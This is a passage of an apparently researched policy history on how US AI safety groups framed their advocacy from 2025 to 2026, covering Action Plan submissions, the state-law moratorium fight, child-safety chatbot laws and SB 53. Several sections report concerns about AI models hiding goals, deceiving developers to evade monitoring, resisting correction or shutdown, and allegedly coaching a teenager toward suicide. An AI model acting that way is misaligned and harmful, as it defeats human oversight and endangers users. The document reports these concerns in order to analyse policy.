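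Delaney thought each of these claims was more likely than not, but put the chance of the whole sequence happening at only about one in four. That estimate treats the claims as largely independent and multiplies their probabilities: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25. The inputs are one person's guesses, and Delaney acknowledged that the claims are not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight.

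### What the groups asked the White House for

Trump's January 2025 order called for an AI Action Plan, and the White House asked the public what the plan should include. Safety groups responded in mid-March, and their submissions show how different organizations presented themselves to the same reader at the same time.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) was the boldest attempt to please that reader. Its author, Jason Van Beek, had advised John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, for 20 years. His first heading was about protecting "the presidency from power loss to an out-of-control AI or rival authority". Under it he asked for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control. He also wanted every advanced system to have an off-switch that would stop it automatically if it behaved dangerously, and that only a human could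 reset.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* followed the three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*. MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* put existential risk first, as its 2024 strategy would suggest. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave a more technical account in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025).

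| Group | Leading reason | Main demands | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Protecting the presidency and American interests | Moratorium on uncontrollable AI; off-switches; export controls on the most dangerous models; antitrust enforcement | Puts loss of control first; executive summary does not mention extinction |
| MIRI | Existential risk to humanity | More government capacity; US technological leadership; coordination with China; limits on the spread of dangerous AI | Names extinction |
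| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | American leadership and security | Chip export controls and location checks; offensive cyber capabilities; reporting by frontier developers; domestic chip production | Published summary names neither |
| METR | Rapid progress toward AI that works alone and speeds up AI research | Better security and internal controls at AI companies; formal standards for measuring models | Describes loss of control: AI that hides malign goals and resists correction |

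The Future of Life Institute had changed its argument more than its demand. It still wanted to stop some of the most ambitious work in the industry, though the new moratorium was narrower than the pause it had wanted in 2023 and covered only systems that might escape control. An AI that nobody could control would be a problem for everyone, including the president, and the institute now made the case in terms of his office. In its submission, it warned of "existential challenges to the presidency", using a word that safety groups had long applied to threats to humanity.

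Van Beek used China in a similar way. He wanted the government to end the "free giveaway" of the most dangerous American models to adversaries, with no exception for open-source models, which anyone can download. The chips that ran such models would need a license that was regularly renewed, and would shut off if it lapsed or if they left an approved area. Readers worried about China could see these controls as a way to keep American technology at home, but the controls would also give the government a means of shutting AI down, which mattered to readers worried about loss of control.

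MIRI did nearly the opposite, giving its real reason openly but asking for less than the worldwide shutdown it wanted. The summary of its submission mentions "maintaining US technological leadership" but not a shutdown. MIRI also told the White House that its recommendations would be worth adopting regardless of one's views on extinction risk. Its demand for coordination with China came closest to its larger aim, because a worldwide halt would be impossible without that coordination.

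The Action Fund changed both its reasons and its demands. It had campaigned for SB 1047's rules on developers, and it still wanted frontier developers to report more to the government. But most of its new requests concerned chips, spying and cyberweapons. It also suggested "potentially repositioning the AI Safety Institute to focus on export control enforcement". Other safety groups had spent February defending the institute as the government's source of expertise on AI models. With that new focus, the institute would have been safer politically but would have done much less to find out whether American models were dangerous.

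METR changed its message the least. Its warning that AI systems might hide malign goals could easily have appeared in a 2023 paper. The renamed American institute left almost exactly this danger off its list of risks in June. METR could describe the danger without calling for a halt or raising alarm about China, perhaps because it presented itself as a specialist in measurement.

Some groups combined the language of safety and national security less smoothly. ControlAI, a London campaign group, compared superintelligence with nerve gas and lab-grown plagues in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* and said that no person, company or government should try to build it. It then called for "a different path, one that keeps America in control", although the ban would presumably apply to the American government too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*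 (2025) avoided this tension by presenting its proposals as ways to build trust in American AI and deny advantages to adversaries.

### What the Action Plan contained

The administration published its plan on July 23, 2025, and some of it would have pleased the safety groups. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists support for semiconductor manufacturing, cybersecurity, biosecurity, evaluations of AI models and assessments of their national security risks. The plan also backed research on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Under the plan, officials were to explore location checks on advanced chips, which the Action Fund had wanted to make mandatory.

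Other parts of the plan went against what AI safety organizations wanted. It encouraged open-source AI, whereas the Future of Life Institute wanted strict limits on the most dangerous open models. It ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's actions on AI, though the institute had asked the commission to enforce the law more aggressively. Under the plan, the federal government would remove regulations and consider states' AI rules when distributing funding. The plan did not include a moratorium or mandatory off-switches.

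The matches don't show that the safety groups influenced the plan. The administration already wanted to make more chips in America and compete with China. Companies, universities and defense think tanks were asking for some of the same things, and the government had been restricting chip exports to China since 2022. The groups had also chosen their requests partly by guessing what this White House might accept, so some matches were likely even if the groups had no influence.

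Success with a request that officials did not welcome would be better evidence of influence. The Future of Life Institute made some requests of this kind, but officials did not grant them. Interpretability is a more plausible example of influence, because safety researchers had promoted it for years and it was not an obvious part of a program for American dominance. But the armed forces also have reason to want AI they can understand, so officials may have come to the idea independently of safety groups. Establishing influence would require evidence that a draft changed after a group intervened, or an official's confirmation that the group had influenced it.

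### Whether the argument feeds the race

An advocate who tells politicians that America must lead in AI may get export controls, but may also convince them that every safeguard is a delay. The Action Fund, for example, urged the government in its submission to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology" and recommended guaranteed supplies of drones and robots under competitiveness. A White House that wanted to speed up AI could agree with both and ignore the reporting requirements.

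In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, accused firms including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft of presenting regulation as surrender to China (Brakel, 2025). A month earlier, the institute's own submission had praised "maintaining global dominance". Although the companies cited China to argue against rules and the institute cited it to argue for them, both taught officials to judge a rule by its effect on the contest with China, and the companies were better placed to win on that test.

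In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accused AI companies above all, but also AI safety organizations, of "safety revisionism". By this they meant replacing the established methods of safety engineering with vague substitutes that make it easier to rush AI into military use.

In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Builders then have to show that their system stays within such a limit in the setting where it will be used. Khlaaf and Myers West argued that AI companies test general models for dangerous abilities and promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what probability of one would be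 too high. Such tests can't show that a model is reliable enough to help choose military targets. Yet companies and their allies pointed to an arms race and to "speculative" existential risks as reasons to lower the standard.

They thought Vance's speech in Paris showed the result. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and then praised reliable power plants, apparently not realizing that safety engineering makes them reliable. In their view, he could do this because AI researchers had stopped using "safety" in its ordinary sense.

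Khlaaf and Myers West criticize the companies in detail but offer much weaker evidence against the advocacy groups. The safety frameworks they fault came largely from AI developers such as Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's regularly tested off-switches are closer to traditional safety engineering than to revisionism. The Action Fund's talk of drones and a race is easier to criticize. Khlaaf and Myers West also disagree with most safety groups about the facts. They regard AI systems that act against their developers as speculation, while most safety groups consider such systems the main problem. Certifying each system for a particular use may not catch one that behaves well only during testing.

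Hendrycks and colleagues answered the charge of racing by opposing an American program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to reach superintelligence first, which they said rivals would detect and try to stop. They wanted the United States to compete in chips and drones while both sides held back from the most dangerous AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja added that states are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, so deterrence could lead to an enforceable agreement. Even *Against racing to AGI* does not count MAIM as racing, though it doubts the strategy would work, because mutual deterrence would slow both countries down.

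This is a good defense of the paper, but not of how the Action Fund presented it to the White House. In the paper, American projects are subject to deterrence too, but the Action Fund's summary describes only the United States and its allies deterring "strategic competitors". The summary omits the word "mutual" and most of the restraint on American companies. An official who read only the summary would have concluded that safety experts wanted a stronger America with better cyberweapons.

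Others argued more directly against racing on national security grounds. Mazarr proposed that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, share more information, and protect their societies against AI-assisted attacks and accidents, though he too wanted America to avoid falling behind. In April 2026, *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller, warned that an all-out race to build AI with general human-level abilities would itself put American security at serious risk. This gave Washington a self-interested reason to slow down, which the Action Fund's summary had not done.

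## May to December 2025: child protection and the fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, while the White House was still writing its Action Plan, House Republicans passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. This was preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws, but Congress had no AI rules of its own to replace them. Some members had not noticed the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then said she would have voted against it had she known about the provision, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI provision in ‘big, beautiful bill’ splits Republicans*.

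The ban threatened the safety groups more directly than the loss of a word had, because after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the most promising bills on frontier models were still in state legislatures. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York would both make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leicht had advised the groups to keep their distance from state bills, but they could hardly stay out of the fight while Congress banned such laws. In Washington, at least, they went from asking Congress to pass rules to asking it not to stop the states from passing any.

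To get the bill through the Senate with a simple majority, Republicans had to show that each provision affected the budget. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban to meet that test. A state could share in a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI. Cruz said the condition applied only to states that "voluntarily" sought the money, according to The Dallas Express (2025). Encode AI (2025), the youth-led group that had supported SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, argued that a state that took any of the new money would also risk its share of $42.5 billion in broadband funding. If Cruz was right, California could have turned down the money and passed SB 53 anyway.

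### What the safety groups said

Encode worked mainly through coalitions with children's organizations. In May it joined Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, and two others in leading a letter against the ban from 77 organizations. By late June they had more than 140. The signatories wrote that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control", and that they knew "what this would mean for our children". They listed the kinds of state law the ban would block, including those on "hyper-sexualized AI companions", social media algorithms and whistleblowers. Of these, only the whistleblower laws had much to do with frontier models. SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring, would protect employees who reported dangers at AI companies.

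Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that Brad Carson led, did much of the organizing. MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that the group had helped assemble a coalition of more than 130 groups and another of 260 state legislators, and gather over 25,000 petitions from voters. It also held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers a few days before the vote. Carson said afterward that the ban had failed partly because it threatened "so many laws important to voters". His examples were children's online safety, protections for artists, consumer safeguards and transparency rules.

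The Future of Life Institute signed the letter from more than 130 groups, which discussed children, artists and consumers but did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. In March the institute had asked the White House to stop companies from building AI that might escape control. The omission from the letter is weak evidence that the institute had dropped its earlier case, because a letter with that many signatories can include only what all of them will accept. The danger to child protection laws was also real, and the ban was so broad that almost anyone who wanted a rule about AI had an honest reason to oppose it.

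The Alliance for Secure AI did raise the subject. It planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives that some of their own leaders, including Cruz, had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue". Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, also made the more conventional argument that states could try out laws before Congress adopted them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, compared the ban to free trade agreements, which he said had put innovation first and "had consequences for the American people".

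### Republicans against the ban

On June 27, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's goal of "AI dominance", which made it hard to accuse them of wanting to slow the industry. They defended laws their states had already passed, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children, and Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI.

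Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to Cruz and his fellow Texas senator, John Cornyn, on June 30. According to The Dallas Express, she warned that the ban would undo the state's work to fight child pornography and discrimination, protect personal data and hold large technology companies to account. She also accused Congress of "trampling on states rights". The Texas legislature had just passed a law that, among other things, prohibited using AI to encourage self-harm, and its next regular session was about two years away. Paxton, a former teacher and school counselor, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she wanted light regulation but that "we don't beta-test on our kids". She may have had other motives, since her husband was running for Cornyn's seat.

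### The compromise

Cruz most needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had spent years on children's online safety. On Sunday, June 29, they agreed on a version that would last five years instead of ten and exempt some state laws, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn cared about voice and likeness laws because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations. But the draft still banned laws that regulated AI models themselves, as Gross (2025) noted in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill’s ‘vote-a-rama’*.

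The exemption also had two conditions. A state law had to be "generally applicable" and had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to the text in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. A law against possessing images of child abuse, however they were made, would probably have met both conditions. But New York was considering a bill to make chatbot companies give out a suicide hotline when a conversation turned to self-harm. It applied only to AI and was supposed to burden AI companies, so a company could have argued in court that the exemption did not cover the bill.

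Americans for Responsible Innovation said this "loophole" would catch even the ELVIS Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The 130 groups made the same argument at greater length and asked senators to remove the whole provision. If Cruz had drafted a better exemption, it could have protected every law about children and still left SB 53 and the RAISE Act exposed. The safety groups would then have had to explain why that wasn't enough, and the letters about children would not have helped them.

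The deal lasted about a day. On Monday evening Blackburn called the language "unacceptable" because it gave states less room to protect children than the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill she was sponsoring. Woolf reports that Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump adviser, and others had contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the provision, and after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

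### Why senators voted against it

The 99 senators, who included Cruz, did not agree on much else. NOTUS's *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision* had reported that Mike Rounds of South Dakota supported the concept of a moratorium and that most of the Republican senators NOTUS approached liked its aims. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, noted that only hours earlier the moratorium had seemed likely to survive (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Once it was clear that the ban would lose, senators had little to gain by voting for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted for it anyway because he thought a patchwork of state laws would help China.

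The close contest had come earlier. There were 47 Democrats in the Senate, nearly all of them opposed to the ban, so four Republican defectors would have been enough to remove it. The Texas Tribune named four Republicans as the most ardent opponents, and their reasons differed:

- Blackburn wanted to protect "kids, creators, and conservatives" from technology companies, in the words of a statement from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).
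- Josh Hawley of Missouri talked to NOTUS about people's right to control their data and their art. In The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*, he talked about lost jobs.
- Ron Johnson of Wisconsin favored letting states experiment and had little faith in Congress's ability to write laws on AI.
- Rand Paul of Kentucky disliked the federal government "telling states they can or cannot do anything".

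Child protection was therefore a leading reason for only one of the four, Blackburn, but it mattered because she was the one Cruz came closest to winning over. No exemption would have satisfied Paul, who objected to the federal government giving the order at all. Democrats had further reasons. Cantwell, for example, wanted states to keep their laws on robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars.

The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) mostly credits conservatives with the moratorium's defeat. In it, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed the moratorium, attributed the defeat to Republican hostility to large technology companies. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, had urged Bannon's audience to call their senators and texted Trump to ask him to stay neutral. Greene came closest to the safety groups' worry when she wrote that nobody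 knew what AI would be able to do within a decade, and that tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous".

The safety groups probably helped. They brought objectors together, and Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Republican state lawmakers a platform in the final week. But much of the evidence for this comes from the groups themselves, and the Republicans who mattered most had strong reasons of their own to object. Leicht had argued that the groups would have to make concessions to win bipartisan support. Here they won it with almost none, because this time they were asking Congress not to act.

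### The Raine case and the chatbot bills

Parents joined the fight early. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In June she wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

A second case brought the subject far more attention. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, had died by suicide in April 2025. On August 26 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated, encouraged and assisted their son's plans, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they brought seven claims, including wrongful death, and argued that ChatGPT was a defectively designed product and that OpenAI had failed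 to warn people about it.

The case did not fit the official language of security, because nobody had used ChatGPT to attack Adam. If the allegations are true, an AI system did terrible harm that its developer had not intended, which is closer to what the safety groups had always feared than a terrorist using a chatbot. The prospect of paying damages to a family that sues makes companies more careful, but product liability is a poor remedy for the groups' largest fear, human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

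On September 16, Matthew Raine told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that ChatGPT had spent months "coaching" his son toward suicide (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described this as the first major congressional hearing on chatbot safety. Garcia and a third parent also testified, as did witnesses from Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association, but no one from an AI safety organization did.

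New rules followed quickly in California, where Newsom signed SB 243 in October. The law requires companies to have safety protocols for companion chatbots and to do more when they know a user is a minor, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). In Washington, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. In April 2026, Cornyn told the Judiciary Committee that he supported the bill and praised Paxton's leadership on the issue, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn (2026).

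The safety groups talked about these cases but mostly claim credit for other results. Peyton Hornberger, who ran communications for the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the Raine suit was waking people up. She also put harm to children and "existential threats" in separate "buckets" of concern, and said the current wave of state policy dealt with the first. MacKenzie, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed to the Take It Down Act, a May 2025 federal law against publishing sexual images, including AI fakes, without the subject's consent.

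The clearest record is the list of recent wins on Encode's website, which includes the defeat of the moratorium, the Take It Down Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law that requires outside audits of frontier companies. The list has no law on companion chatbots. Encode may have supported such laws without listing them, but it evidently put a good deal of its effort into regulating frontier developers. It also still warns about loss of control, writing on the same page that AI could "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control".

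### Who has to comply

The laws on Encode's list and the laws that followed the parents' testimony regulate different things.

| Measure | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents; provide channels for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models | Nearly the same as SB 53 |
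| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots | Safety protocols, with extra duties toward known minors |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Providers of AI companions | Keep minors from using them |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | People who publish intimate images without consent; websites and platforms | Do not publish them; remove them within 48 hours of a request |

OpenAI trains frontier models and also runs a chatbot, so several of these measures could apply to different parts of its business at once. If it built a dangerous new model and used it only for its own research, a law on companion chatbots would not cover that model. A small company that rents someone else's model and sells it as a virtual girlfriend would have duties under SB 243 but none under SB 53.

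### Whether protecting children leads to wider rules

Some advocates think this division is temporary. They believe, with a British case as their best example, that a child's death makes politicians notice a technology, an inquiry shows that the company's design was partly to blame, and the resulting law creates powers that governments later use against other dangers.

Molly Russell was 14 when she took her own life in 2017. Her father spoke publicly about the self-harm material Instagram had shown her, and in 2022 a coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. People began to ask why the company's software kept showing teenagers such material, rather than focusing, as they often had, on what teenagers chose to look at. In 2023 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which made platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content and shielding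 children from harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was put in charge of enforcing it.

The law did grow. Ministers can add to the list of priority offenses, and Ofcom can extend its codes of practice, without a new act. After people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to make sexual images of real people, the government moved to cover AI chatbots as well. The act has also survived strong opposition. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, and many users avoid its age checks with software that disguises their location, but Parliament debated repeal and refused.

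So the British case supports part of the argument. Rules that politicians had defended as protection for children spread to new products and to adults. But these additions concern what online services show people or let them do, and don't cover how a developer should test a frontier model before release or what it should do if it can't control one. The government's separate AI bill stalled, and eight years after Molly Russell's death, Britain had much stronger rules for chatbots than for developing the models behind them.

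Even that much would be harder to repeat in the United States, which has no equivalent of the Online Safety Act and no regulator like Ofcom whose powers Congress could extend. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, can't have grown out of its law on chatbots, SB 243, because Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks earlier. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on transparency by frontier developers, four from Democrats, four from Republicans and one from both. A Utah bill on the same subject fits the theory better than California's laws do, because it would also make developers publish plans for protecting children. If legislators pass more bills of that kind, concern for children will have helped to regulate frontier models directly.

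So far it has helped mostly by defending the states' freedom to regulate AI. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law within six months of the Senate vote. Because the moratorium was defeated, California and New York didn't have to choose between these laws and federal money, though the laws might have passed anyway if both states had been willing to refuse the money.

### The exemption for children

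For supporters of preemption, one lesson of the summer was to leave child protection laws alone. Cruz already supported both preemption and child protection, having sponsored the Take It Down Act while preparing to stop states from regulating AI. Blackburn had said that Congress could not block the states "until" it passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. That left room for a bargain in which she might let Congress override the states on frontier models in return for better protection of children.

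Preemption came back in November, when House Republicans considered adding it to the annual defense bill and reporters learned that the White House was drafting an executive order against state AI laws. Congress left preemption out of the bill. Hawley, who in the summer had talked mainly about data, artists and jobs, now warned about chatbots that talk to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules*.

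The industry also appealed to child protection. Leading the Future was a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) backed by AI companies and investors. By late November its nonprofit arm was running 30-second advertisements aimed at policymakers. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the advertisements urged lawmakers to protect "kids, jobs, and IP" by setting AI standards that let American companies win. The industry could now use child protection, which safety groups had cited against federal preemption, to argue for a national standard that might well replace stricter state laws.

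The order Trump signed in December called for a federal law to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It exempted state child safety laws, which the safety groups had talked about most in June, from that plan. The order also set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. One possible ground, quoted by the German Marshall Fund, was that a law forced developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment. The administration could use that argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which the safety groups had worked hardest to pass and which consist mostly of disclosure and reporting requirements.

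An order can't preempt state law on its own, because only Congress has clear authority to do so, and many lawyers expected challenges. The exemption also didn't satisfy everyone who cared about children. Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump's order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported continued resistance in Texas. In November, Paxton and 15 other state senators, seven of them Democrats, had urged Cruz and Cornyn to oppose any federal limit on state AI rules, citing privacy and discrimination as well as child pornography.

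By March 2026, Paxton was discussing the terms of federal preemption. In *Letter to Senator Cornyn & Senator Cruz*, Paxton, Alvarado and colleagues (2026) asked for a federal duty of care toward children online and for "balanced preemption language" that would let states protect children more strictly than Congress did. Congress could grant both requests and still preempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

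## June 2025 to spring 2026: whether to speak of extinction

The coalition letters against the moratorium had too many signatories to reveal much about any one group, so documents that the groups wrote alone are better evidence. By mid-2025, some groups that had warned about extinction or humanity's future no longer did so when they wrote to the government. Others thought this was a serious mistake and set out to talk about extinction as bluntly as they could.

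### What the groups stopped saying

The change is clearest at the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, left both extinction and loss of control out of the published summary of its advice to the White House in March 2025. The closest it came was a warning about "destabilizing AI projects", which it expected from America's rivals. In September the center used a milder term with its own readers too. Its *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the bill as one that would "regulate catastrophic risk", though "catastrophic risk" was the bill's own term.

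The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had not changed his mind, since *Superintelligence Strategy* discussed human extinction that same month. The center still made the claim to readers of long papers about AI, but not to the officials it lobbied.

In 2025 the Center for AI Policy continued to warn about losing control of AI, but it described a less severe outcome than before. It had introduced its model law in April 2024 with a warning about humanity's future. *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) gave as its worst outcome a total loss of control that could "kill millions of people", a disaster on the scale of a world war, but one humanity would survive. The center still described the cause as models that deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down, and it quoted a former OpenAI researcher on "a robot rebellion".

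It also asked for less. Its first priority was now national security audits by outside experts, which would help the security agencies understand the threat. The summary of its submission did not mention the permits for advanced AI that it had wanted in 2024.

Some of this was deliberate. *Request for information for a new US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)*, a post on a forum where many people in the movement exchange advice, warned that the new administration might not be receptive to safety. It said a submission could still be worth the small effort, especially if it presented safety as serving American leadership and competitiveness.

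But the retreat had started before Trump returned to office. In June 2024 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 1047, the bill that Newsom later vetoed. Their analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies about loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and later quotes the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the 2023 statement on extinction.

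The passages that the analysis quotes from the sponsors' letters of support are much milder. The Action Fund wrote that Californians' safety "could be imperiled" and the nation's security seriously harmed. Encode Justice mentioned national security and public safety. Neither passage contains the word "extinction", so the legislature's staff described the movement's central fear more plainly than the sponsors did.

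MIRI, which had named extinction in its own submission in March, continued to warn of it. Two months later, its researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the default course of AI development had "a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction". They listed misuse by terrorists and war between great powers among the dangers, as the Action Fund might have, but they also warned of loss of control. MIRI wanted to influence officials as much as the Action Fund did, so the need for access can't fully explain why the Action Fund stopped mentioning extinction when MIRI did not.

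### The wording of SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's second bill on frontier models, SB 53, came before the same Assembly committee in September 2025. This time the staff presented it as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) mentions extinction only at the end of a passage on loss of control, where it quotes the 2023 statement. It also notes that experts disagree considerably about how much danger rogue or deceptive AI poses. Wiener told the committee that the bill would demonstrate "that safety does not stifle success".

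AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's purpose clause, in which the Legislature declared that it wanted to address "potential catastrophic risk" and "create more transparency". It gave three examples of such risk: AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. To count as catastrophic, a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, as one airliner crash could, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

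Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not use the word "extinction", but it is more explicit about loss of control. SB 1047 addressed this indirectly, through crimes that a model might commit without much supervision. SB 53 has a similar clause and also covers a model that causes great harm while "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. They must report this even if nobody has been hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

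| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No mention | No mention |
| Loss of control | Implied, through crimes by a model with little human supervision | Named in the findings and covered in the definitions |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
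| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training; 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The demands had shrunk far more than the wording. To satisfy opponents, Wiener dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut SB 53's largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its largest fine for a first violation would have been more than $10 million. To count as a large developer under SB 53, a company must earn over $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

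Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it relied on disclosure rather than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalize what the company and many of its competitors already did. That made the bill easier to pass but meant it would change less. Its main use was to stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices when competition got harder.

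Some people in the movement attributed its modest demands to closeness with the AI industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that many of its members risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

### Soares's case for speaking plainly

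In June 2025 MIRI published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, in which its president, Nate Soares, criticized the habit of softening the message. He thought more people, especially those who worked in policy, should say what they believed about AI "loudly and often". He considered it cowardly to leave out the main point, even if one stated the rest confidently.

He argued first that listeners copy a speaker's embarrassment. People are good at noticing social cues, so if an advocate mentions extinction with an apologetic laugh, the official learns that the belief is slightly shameful. If the advocate treats extinction as an obvious and serious problem, the official is more likely to do the same. An advocate who has failed with the apologetic approach may conclude that officials can't bear to hear about extinction, when they were responding to the apology.

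He illustrated this with a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" and thought the process could start within three years.

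Soares's second argument was that people doubt a warning of disaster when the proposed remedy is too mild. They conclude that the danger is probably not real, or that whoever is giving the warning wants the remedy for some other reason. Soares thought politicians had reacted to SB 1047 in this way. They heard that AI might be disastrous, saw a bill about paperwork, and found the combination "fishy".

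Soares quoted Ted Cruz, who had said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who had said that it would "entrench the tech incumbents". Neither was arguing about whether AI might kill everyone. Soares believed they saw AI as an ordinary young industry whose biggest companies wanted rules to keep competitors out.

The argument about remedies is good, but Soares made it easier to make by describing SB 1047 as a bill that "more-or-less" required annual safety reports. The version that passed would also have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. His description fits SB 53 much better. Legislators also know that campaigners often ask for a small first step because they can't get a large one, so supporting a modest bill doesn't have to make campaigners look dishonest.

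### The evidence from the book's endorsements

Soares had new evidence from the responses to a book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. The book did not soften its message, and the two had been asking prominent people to endorse it. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, gave a qualified statement. The seventh said they had no time, which Soares admitted might have been a polite refusal.

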